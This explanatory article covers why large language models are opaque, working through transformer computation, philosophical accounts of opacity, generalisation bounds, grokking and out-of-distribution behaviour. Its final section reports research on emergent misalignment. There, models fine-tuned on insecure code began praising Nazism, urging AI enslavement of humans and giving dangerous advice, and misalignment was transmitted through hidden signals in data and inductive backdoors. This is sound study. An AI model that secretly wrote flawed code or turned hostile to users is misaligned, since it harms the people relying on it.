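# Opacity of large language models: what probing and ablation reveal about their internal representations

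## In what sense is a large language model opaque?

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and produce their answers one piece at a time by repeating this computation. Most large language models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. What a given model does depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which a training algorithm sets rather than an engineer. The algorithm starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them so that the correct next piece of text becomes slightly more probable.

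Anyone with a copy of a large language model can read all its parameters and record every intermediate result. Yet the people who build these models generally cannot say why a model gives one answer rather than another. Philosophers and computer scientists call this opacity.

### One prompt through a transformer

Take the unfinished sentence "Data visualization empowers", an example from Cho, Kim and colleagues' *Transformer Explainer* (2024), an interactive tool that runs the small language model GPT-2 in a web browser. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here there are four: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". It then swaps each token for a list of numbers and adds information about the token's position. In the smallest version of GPT-2 the list has 768 entries. This list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running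 vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. ("Reading" here means multiplying the vector by a matrix of parameters, and "writing" means adding a new vector to it.)

The residual streams then pass through twelve blocks, each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of twelve attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes three vectors of 64 numbers from each token's residual stream, called the query, the key and the value. To calculate how much "powers" should draw on "em", the head takes the dot product of the query of "powers" with the key of "em" and divides it by the square root of 64, which gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores for the current and earlier tokens into weights that sum to one; the head cannot use later tokens. If the weights are 0.8 on "em" and 0.2 on "powers"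 itself, the head's result vector at "powers" is 0.8 times the value of "em" plus 0.2 times the value of "powers".

Textbook accounts stack the result vectors of all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by a single output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that one can cut this matrix into slices, one for each head, and get exactly the same answer as a sum:

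$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \dots + W_O^{12} r^{12}$$

Here $r^{k}$ is the result vector of head $k$, and $W_O^{k}$ is that head's slice of 64 columns. Each head therefore adds a separate term to the residual stream, so it makes sense to ask what the vector would have been without head 7. This separation holds only within the block. Every later component responds nonlinearly to the summed vector, so removing one term also changes the terms added later.

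The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It contains 3,072 units, the "neurons" of the network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries, adds a constant, and passes the total through a function that keeps large positive values and pushes negative ones towards zero. The result is the unit's activation. The network multiplies a fixed list of 768 numbers belonging to the unit by this activation and adds the product to the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which attention moves and combines information across tokens, while feed-forward units often transform it or retrieve facts.

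After the last block the model multiplies the residual stream of the final token, "powers", by one more matrix. This gives a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling rule picks a token, perhaps "users", appends it to the text, and the whole computation starts again. (The account above leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues also set aside.)

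### Why reading the numbers is not enough

For a three-word input, the smallest GPT-2 model computes about 147,000 unit activations from some 124 million parameters. It has 12 blocks, while GPT-3 has 96. All of the small model's values can be recorded in a log file. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares such access to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers are of little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

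A complete record of a system's workings is hard to understand partly because of its size, but it may also describe the system in the wrong terms. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys illustrates this in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008) by quoting the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Its output would be "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature in it without already knowing what to look for. Researchers have not yet settled which quantities should play the role for language models that temperature plays for water.

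Researchers could fairly label a single unit "blue" if it were active on the word "blue" and inactive otherwise, and if changing its activation moved the output towards or away from blue things. Some units come close to this, but many others respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader, a property called polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues define it strictly, calling a unit polysemantic if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and if intervening on it affects the model's behaviour with respect to both. A label for such a unit would have to be a list of concepts, with no guarantee that the list was complete.

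The individual entries of the residual stream are even worse candidates. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, without changing the model's behaviour, so no single entry has special standing. If the residual stream represents a property, it may do so along any direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the entries.

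Representing properties as directions may also explain polysemanticity. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. For example, two numbers can encode three properties, A, B and C, if each property is assigned an arrow of length one in a plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. When only A is present, a readout along A's arrow gives 1 and readouts along the other two give −0.5, so a rule that discards negative values recovers the right answer. When A and B are both present, their readouts fall to 0.5 each, and when all three are present, the arrows cancel. The scheme therefore saves space as long as the properties seldom occur together, but it makes each number hard to interpret alone, because the horizontal coordinate shifts with A, with B and with C. A space with hundreds or thousands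 of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

Superposition is a popular explanation for the polysemantic units that researchers often observe, but Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis, not an established fact about large models. They cite Lecomte and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that units can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every property to have its own.

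### What makes a model opaque

Humphreys's definition of opacity, which he wrote for computer simulations, has become the usual starting point. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity in this sense is relative to whoever is trying to understand the process. Simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run through too many steps, too fast, for any person or group to check. The same is true of the run that completes "Data visualization empowers". Philosophers still reason this way. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), for example, gives complexity beyond human comprehension as a main reason why models are black boxes.

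The definition does not specify which property of a neural network makes it opaque. Anders Søgaard addresses that question in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), where he first distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it maps inputs to outputs as it does. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data produced its parameters. A doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray, or by saying that the patient resembles earlier patients who had cancer. Inference-opacity rules out the first kind of explanation, and training-opacity rules out the second.

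Writers had attributed the opacity of deep networks to at least five properties: their size, their use of continuous values, their nonlinearity, the lack of any assigned meaning for their inner variables, and their learning from small batches of data in a particular order. Søgaard tests these by starting with a model that everyone agrees is transparent, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules) or a small naive Bayes classifier (which combines simple probabilities that one can compute by hand), adding one property, and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. He argues that removing the properties from a deep network one at a time would fail if more than one causes opacity, because those that remain could keep the network opaque.

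Three of the possible causes of opacity (nonlinearity, continuous values and compound variables) do not by themselves make a model opaque. People understand small decision trees, which are nonlinear, and small naive Bayes classifiers, which use continuous values. A tree also remains understandable when one of its nodes stands for a compound of several inputs, as mass is volume times density.

Size can make even a simple model opaque, because no one can survey a decision tree with a million nested rules. Søgaard argues that this also applies to naive Bayes, even though its parameters can be inspected one by one. For a short film review, "these eight words outweighed those four" is an explanation of sorts, but it stops being one when there are thousands of words on each side. Size does not cause training-opacity, however, because each parameter of even a huge naive Bayes model is still a simple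 statistic of the data.

Training-opacity arises from the order in which a network processes its training examples. A network with only two parameters is easy to run by hand, but if thousands of examples adjusted those parameters in a random order that nobody recorded, no one can reconstruct how they got their values. Søgaard notes that some step-by-step algorithms provably reach the same result whatever the order of the examples, so they avoid this problem. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, treat training as a complex dynamical system, sensitive to its random starting weights as well as to its data. They conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because a procedure without these features would no longer learn in the same way.

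Søgaard admits that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity, though he knows of no small model that is inference-opaque. The toy example of superposition, which stores three properties in two numbers, fits his view because it is confusing only briefly. But size does not make every kind of model equally hard to understand. A balanced decision tree with a million endpoints reaches any single answer after about twenty yes-or-no questions, which a reader can list. GPT-2 uses nearly all its parameters in every prediction, and its intermediate results are unlabeled. Søgaard's definition puts the giant tree and the transformer in the same class because it asks for an explanation "in general", though explaining a particular answer is much easier for the tree.

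Florian Boge argued in 2022 that deep networks are opaque in a way that nothing else is. He separates how a network learns, where he finds the same kind of complexity as in simulations, from what it has learned. A simulation starts from equations whose symbols stand for things in the world, whereas a network's parameters stand for nothing in advance, and training may settle on patterns for which scientists have no concept. One of his examples is a 2014 particle physics study by Baldi and colleagues. They found that deep networks did almost as well on low-level detector readings alone as when they also received quantities that physicists had derived from those readings, such as the mass of a decayed particle. Other algorithms depended heavily on the derived quantities. The networks had apparently extracted equivalent information unaided, and physicists could recognise it only because they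 already knew what it was. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) traces a similar idea in Humphreys's later work, "representational opacity", which covers representations that match no familiar linguistic concept and that may, in some cases, remain unknowable.

Søgaard replies that none of this is unique to deep networks, since other learning algorithms, such as large ensembles of simpler models, are also inference-opaque. He seems to be right about this, but Boge's distinction still holds because it concerns a different kind of ignorance. Someone could trace every step by which a network arrives at "users" and still not know what regularity of English, or of the world, those steps exploit.

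In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reject the word "opacity". They observe that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and conclude that the central challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Their disagreement with Humphreys is mostly about terms, since on his account a process is opaque precisely because its complexity is beyond human reach. The theory of training they expect would also predict only coarse averages, not explain a single answer. Still, the ability to measure everything matters in practice, because a neuroscientist can rarely record every cell in a brain, or switch one off and rerun the same thought, while anyone with a copy of a language model can do the equivalent in an afternoon.

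Researchers use that access in a few basic ways. In probing, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from a model's activations, without changing the model. In an intervention, they change an activation partway through a run and let the rest of the computation continue. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output on another input.

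## Why does a model with billions of parameters not simply memorise its training text?

A language model that only stored its training text could score well on that text but would fail on new sentences. Large language models do memorise some of it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026) reviews evidence that repetition in the data is a main cause of word-for-word memorisation, that models can also piece a passage together from near-duplicates, and that memorisation is likely to increase with model size. Yet models usually predict new text from the same sources almost as well as the text they trained on.

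### Three parts of the loss

Training lowers a model's loss, which at each position in the text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on it, and one that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of 10.8 nats.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, split the average loss on new text into three parts:

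$$\text{test loss} = \text{irreducible error} + \text{approximation gap} + \text{generalisation gap}$$

The irreducible error is the loss that would remain even with perfect knowledge of how people produce text, because even then nobody could be sure which name follows "My sister is called". The approximation gap is the model's training loss minus the irreducible error, and the generalisation gap is its test loss minus its training loss. Suppose the irreducible error is 1.7 nats, the training loss 2.0 and the test loss 2.05. The approximation gap is then 0.3 and the generalisation gap 0.05. A model that had memorised everything would have a training loss near zero and a generalisation gap of at least about 1.7.

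In real language models, the generalisation gap is tiny compared with the other two parts, at least when training passes over the data only a few times. A theory of generalisation has to explain why the gap is so small.

### Why the classical argument fails

A model can fit its training data because it has found a real pattern, or because it is flexible enough to fit anything. Classical statistical learning theory guards against the second possibility by limiting the flexibility, or capacity, of the set of models that training can choose from. Rademacher complexity measures capacity by how well the best model in the set can match labels chosen by coin flips. If no model in the set can match these random labels, a good fit to real data is evidence of a real pattern. If some model can match them perfectly, the theory's upper limit on the generalisation gap becomes vacuous, meaning it is no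 lower than the worst possible gap.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image classifiers can generalise to new images even though they have the capacity to memorise their training data. They trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified every training image correctly and 86% of new ones. When they retrained the network with the same settings but replaced all the training labels with random ones, it still matched every training label but got 9.8% of new images right, which is chance level. On the larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted 95% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

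The network and the training method were the same in both runs, so no measure that depends only on those can account for the difference. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if training could reach only a small part of the set of possible models, it would have failed on the random labels, so a limit of that kind cannot account for the difference either. The usual precautions against overfitting, such as penalising large parameters, do not explain it. Zhang and colleagues obtained the 86% result without them, and adding them raised it only to 89%.

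The number of parameters is a poor guide to capacity. The family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, but Sterkenburg and colleagues note that it has infinite capacity by a standard measure.

Language models differ from these image classifiers in one important way. Developers who want the best model for a fixed computing budget train it on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter holds 3 bits, the model has 0.15 bits of storage per training token. But a training loss of 2 nats leaves about 2.9 bits per token unpredicted, so the model would need some nineteen times its storage to memorise the rest. Simple arithmetic therefore rules out total memorisation. It does not rule out a large generalisation gap, because a model could still waste much of its storage on accidents of the training text. (Counted by documents, the balance is reversed: Finzi and colleagues note that modern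 models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.)

### A preference for simple solutions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the results of Zhang and colleagues are not unique to neural networks or hard to understand. A learning method can choose from an enormous set of models and still generalise, provided that it favours simple models among those that fit the data.

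Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many powers of x and a penalty that rises with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, countless settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, but training produces the straight line because it has the lowest penalty. If the data are pure noise, the model uses the high powers and fits the noise as well. Wilson also fitted a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, to CIFAR-10 with some of the labels altered. It fitted every training label, and its accuracy on new images declined steadily as he altered more labels. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in neural networks.

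Nobody writes such a penalty into a neural network by hand. Wilson suggests that the preference arises partly because, among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy far more of the parameter space than those that do not. He cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew parameter settings at random until one fitted the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones, so the training algorithm need not be the source of the preference.

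### From file size to a guarantee

A model is simple, in one exact sense, if it compresses to a small file. A short argument links file size to generalisation.

Suppose we choose a model before seeing any data and then test it on n independent examples, where the loss on each lies between 0 and Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its average loss on these examples is more than ε below its expected loss is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2}$.

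Training breaks the assumption, because the algorithm picks the model after seeing the examples, and out of many models a few will look good by luck. The remedy is to require that *no* model has a misleadingly low training loss, and to divide the permitted risk of failure, δ, among all of them. Each model h receives a share δP(h), where someone chooses the numbers P(h) in advance so that they add up to at most one. Setting Hoeffding's chance equal to this share and solving for ε gives a limit that holds for all models at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

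$$\text{generalisation gap of } h \;\le\; \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Let P(h) be $2^{-L(h)}$, where L(h) is the length in bits of a file that encodes the model. These shares add up to at most one as long as no file is the beginning of another. The term ln 1/P(h) becomes L(h) ln 2, so the limit depends on file size per training example and not on how many other models training might have chosen. This is because there are few short files, so any of them is unlikely to fit a large data set by accident.

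For a classifier that compresses to 1,000 bits and trains on 100,000 examples, the formula with δ = 5% limits the gap to 5.9 percentage points. At a million bits, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Real networks with many parameters can still have useful limits. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who proved with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

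Unlike capacity measures, the bound also distinguishes a network that has memorised random labels from one that has learned a real pattern. A network that has fitted random labels on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 must encode 50,000 arbitrary choices among ten classes. That takes about 166,000 bits, for which the formula gives a limit above 100 points.

### The bound for a language model

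Text needs some adjustments, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and the loss has no upper limit. Finzi and colleagues keep each training context fixed and ask what the loss would be if the next token were drawn afresh. To cap the loss, they mix a little random guessing into the model's predictions. They also prove a sharper inequality that takes into account how much the loss varies from token to token. Their result has four terms:

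$$\text{gap} \;\le\; C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + Q, \qquad C \approx \frac{N}{D}\, b \ln 2$$

V is the vocabulary size, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and b the number of bits per parameter after rounding. Σ measures how much the loss varies, and Q is the increase in training loss caused by rounding. C is the file size per training token, in nats.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, C is 0.104, which Finzi and colleagues round to 1/9. They take Σ and Q to be about 0.1 each.

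| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| File size times the loss of a random guess, C ln V | 1.22 |
| Variation of the loss, Σ√C | 0.03 |
| Cost of capping the loss, √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Cost of rounding the parameters, Q | 0.10 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

(Without the rounding of C the total is 1.7.) If the training loss is 2 nats, the loss on fresh tokens is at most about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats equals an even choice among 7 tokens, and 3.8 nats an even choice among 45, while a model that had learned nothing would be choosing among 50,000. The guarantee is therefore informative but loose, since the gap in practice is far below 1.8. Strictly, it applies to the rounded model with some guessing mixed in, not to the original.

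The bound also suggests why larger models need not overfit more. If developers increase data in proportion to parameters, the ratio N/D stays constant as models grow. Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public, and found that the variation of the loss and the increase in loss caused by rounding both fell with model size.

The two largest terms in the table fall only if C does, so Finzi and colleagues use a different measure of file size. It is based on sending the training text to someone who trains an identical copy of the model as the text arrives. Sending each token takes as many nats as the model's loss on it at that moment, so the early tokens take many. The total, minus the nats needed to send the text using the finished model, estimates how much information the model has absorbed. In Pythia this quantity grew roughly with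 the square root of the number of parameters, while the training text grew in direct proportion to the number of parameters, so larger models absorbed less per token. At Pythia's sizes this method gives a weaker guarantee than plain file size, but on the fitted trend it would start to give a stronger one at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

The argument takes the shape of the training curve as given, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why models absorb so little. It also does not identify the rule a model has learned. Two models with the same file size and the same losses get the same guarantee, even if one relies on grammar and the other on a shortcut that works equally well on web text. The guarantee also does not cover contexts unlike those in the training data, or a model after fine-tuning, a further round of training that can have surprising effects.

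### How much of the mystery is left

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to calling this an explanation by simplicity. Classical theory proves that a small set of models generalises whatever the data are like, but a compression bound, they argue, is tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible, which is an assumption about the world or about how people collect data. Simplicity also depends on the encoding, because a model that is short in one file format can be long in another.

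The bound holds despite this objection, because it is valid for any encoding fixed in advance. If a trained model can be compressed to a small file, its low training loss is not luck. But the objection does show that an explanation must refer to regularities in the data as well as the network's preference for simple solutions, since the same network finds a compressible solution on real labels and an incompressible one on random labels. Wilson agrees that both matter, and he calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference for simple solutions.

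Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, analyse the training process itself. They divide the possible changes in a network's outputs on its training examples into directions along which training reduces the loss, called the signal channel, and directions along which it does not, called the reservoir. They prove that errors left in the reservoir cannot affect predictions on new examples. In the signal channel, real patterns push the parameters the same way at every step, so their effect grows in proportion to training time. Noise from random batches of examples pushes the parameters back and forth, so its effect grows only with the square root of the time. This would explain how a network can fit noisy labels without much harm. However, their exact formula for deriving test predictions from training predictions holds for squared error, whereas language models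 train on log-probabilities.

Simon and colleagues expect such results to grow into a "learning mechanics". They cite simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, methods for separating out the effects of training settings, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems. But they also write that current understanding "remains primitive" and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. In his monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) stresses that each theory holds under its own assumptions, and that a law relating loss to model size may summarise the data without giving a complete cause.

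Simon and colleagues compare their programme to physics, and the study of the mechanisms inside individual trained networks to biology. Researchers have had some success studying these mechanisms in very small networks.

### Modular addition: a case where looking inside worked

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one block, four attention heads and 512 feed-forward units on this task. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

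The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, while its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and named it grokking.

By examining the parameters and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network computes. It represents each input number as an angle on a circle, through the sine and cosine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. The attention heads and feed-forward units then combine the two inputs using school trigonometry:

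$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

Here θ is the angle of the first number, $w_k a$, and φ that of the second, $w_k b$. A similar identity gives the sine. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by summing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, where every cosine equals 1, so with equal weights the total is 5. For the neighbouring answer 38, the cosine at frequency 14 is still 0.71, but the other four are negative and the total is about −2. Using several frequencies therefore separates answers that would score similarly on one frequency alone.

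Nanda and colleagues tested this account's predictions by ablation. They broke the network's output scores into waves of different frequencies and deleted some of them. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the other frequencies had been interfering slightly. They also removed the ten directions in the feed-forward activations that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies, which raised the loss to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

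Once they knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier stages of training. They measured the network's loss when they kept only the key frequencies, and its loss on the training pairs when they deleted those frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised, and the key frequencies played no part. From then until about pass 9,400, ordinary training and test loss barely moved, but the two measures showed the network steadily shifting from memorised answers to the trigonometric algorithm. This gradual change led to a sudden jump in accuracy only in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, when the network lost what it had memorised and test loss fell.

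The network gave up a solution that already fitted every training pair because of weight decay, a setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at each step. The trigonometric solution needs smaller parameters than the memorised one, so it wins in the long run. Without weight decay or some other such pressure the networks did not grok at all. Here, then, the preference for simple solutions has an identifiable source and leads to an identifiable rule, which the compression bounds could not supply. (In the image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, generalisation did not depend on such pressure.)

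Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that their measures apply only to this task, and that they could not predict when the jump would come. The measures also require knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that networks trained with different settings can learn a different mechanism from the "clock" that Nanda and colleagues had described. Instead of adding the two angles, some networks average the two points on the circle, a method Zhong and colleagues called the "pizza". The same network can use both methods.

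*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer fits all the groups well. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found this pattern in networks of several designs. Their proofs assume that each unit follows a wave of a single frequency, which their experiments largely support. The unified account is less specific than the original one, because it leaves open whether a given network adds angles or averages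 points.

A more recent paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), traces how the waves arise from random starting parameters in two-layer networks, through what it calls a lottery ticket mechanism. It uses this result to explain the whole course of grokking.

The success has been harder to repeat for other kinds of arithmetic. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some modular operations have no known formula of this kind, so there is nothing definite to look for in the parameters. It instead uses two statistics that measure how strongly a few waves dominate. Which of the two tracks progress depends on the operation. There is also no known formula for predicting the next word of an English sentence.

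## Why is it hard to predict what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs?

The compression bounds in the previous section do not cover out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data. A model's behavior on those inputs depends on which rule it has learned, and many rules usually fit the same training data.

Suppose every input has ten yes-or-no properties, so there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the training set covers 900 of them. A rule that fits the training set perfectly can still give either answer on each of the other 124, so $2^{124}$ rules, or about 2 × 10³⁷, fit the data equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the data do not determine the rule.

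A preference for simple rules eliminates most candidates, but it may leave more than one. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with three solved problems (8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3) followed by 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, and a model that continues the series 1, 2, 3 answers 4. Both rules are simple and fit all three examples.

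### One hundred runs of the same training

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed that the rule a language model learns can depend on chance. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer from Google, 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run used the same data and the same starting version of BERT. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier that turns BERT's activations into an answer.

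On new MNLI pairs, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two models agreed, on average, on 93.1% of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic set built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "entails" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. By this shortcut, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail that the doctor paid the actor. On pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, and following the shortcut every time would give 0%. Even the best model was only modestly above chance, so none had reliably learned the grammatical rule.

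McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different parameter settings that fit the data about equally well. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A path of low loss connects models in the same basin, but a path between basins must cross a region of higher loss. The two groups therefore differ measurably in their parameters, although they scored almost the same on the standard test.

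The rule a model follows can also change during a single training run. Wen and colleagues tested successive checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model OLMo3-32B on problems like the one above. It scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks looked stable over the same period.

Noise in training seems to explain only part of these swings. A single further training step barely changed the model's answers, and averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general mechanisms compete for limited capacity with shallow ones learned earlier, and that the most recent training data determine which kind prevails. They have not identified the competing mechanisms. Larger models were steadier on the easier tests but showed the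 same swings on harder ones.

### Does passing one unfamiliar test predict passing another?

Researchers often check for shortcuts with a single diagnostic set such as HANS. A good score would be more reassuring if it also predicted good scores on other unfamiliar data. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues tested whether it does in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), using two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 sentence pairs from MNLI or a similar collection called SNLI. At several points during fine-tuning, they measured the model's accuracy on that collection and on seven others.

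Scores on two test sets may rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues used the model's accuracy on the familiar set to estimate its score on each unfamiliar one, then subtracted that estimate from its actual score. If the expected score on HANS is 60% and the model gets 65%, the difference is +5 points. They then measured how these differences correlated between pairs of test sets.

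One study found no overall pattern in how models' scores on different out-of-distribution test sets correlate. Scores on two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations did not become stronger with model size. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on SNLI, averaged 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The study covers only sentence-pair tasks, but for those it undermines the practice of certifying a model with one out-of-distribution test.

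### Narrow training with broad effects

HANS and PAWS at least use the kind of question that the models were trained on. Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the training data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

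It also changed in ways nobody had trained it to. It sometimes answered harmless questions by asserting that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or giving dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

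The insecure code fits at least two rules, which are to write flawed code and to act against the user's interests. Both rules lead to the same response on every coding request in the training set, but to different responses when a user asks for advice about a marriage. One control experiment separated them by training a model on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The second rule no longer fitted these examples, and the model did not show similar broad misbehaviour. Neither did models trained on secure code or trained to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples matters, as well as their content.

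The misbehaviour appeared more often when questions required answers formatted as Python code. Some models that had seemed unaffected by ordinary questions gave misaligned answers in this format, so a developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have missed the problem in those models.

Training data can cause misalignment without looking suspicious. Betley and colleagues also produced misaligned models by training them on number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil. These sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a related experiment showing that sequences from a misaligned model can cause misalignment even after such numbers are removed.

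*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), a follow-up by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, showed that a small amount of narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in new contexts. It inspired a test by Wen and colleagues, who put 90 to 102 biographical facts about a historical figure into a prompt, each too generic to identify the person on its own. When the facts were about Adolf Hitler, later checkpoints of OLMo3-32B gave his name about 90% of the time. But when the questions required further facts about him, such as the name of his doctor, accuracy varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. A model can thus infer who is speaking without consistently inferring other facts about that person.

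Reports differ on which models are susceptible to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in models above 200 billion parameters but not in those below 70 billion. Betley and colleagues found it in a 32-billion-parameter model and cite work that found it in models as small as 0.5 billion. Part of the disagreement may come from how misalignment is measured, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers misbehave in different ways. The starting checkpoint also matters. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints of one model on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

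### Forecasting the spread

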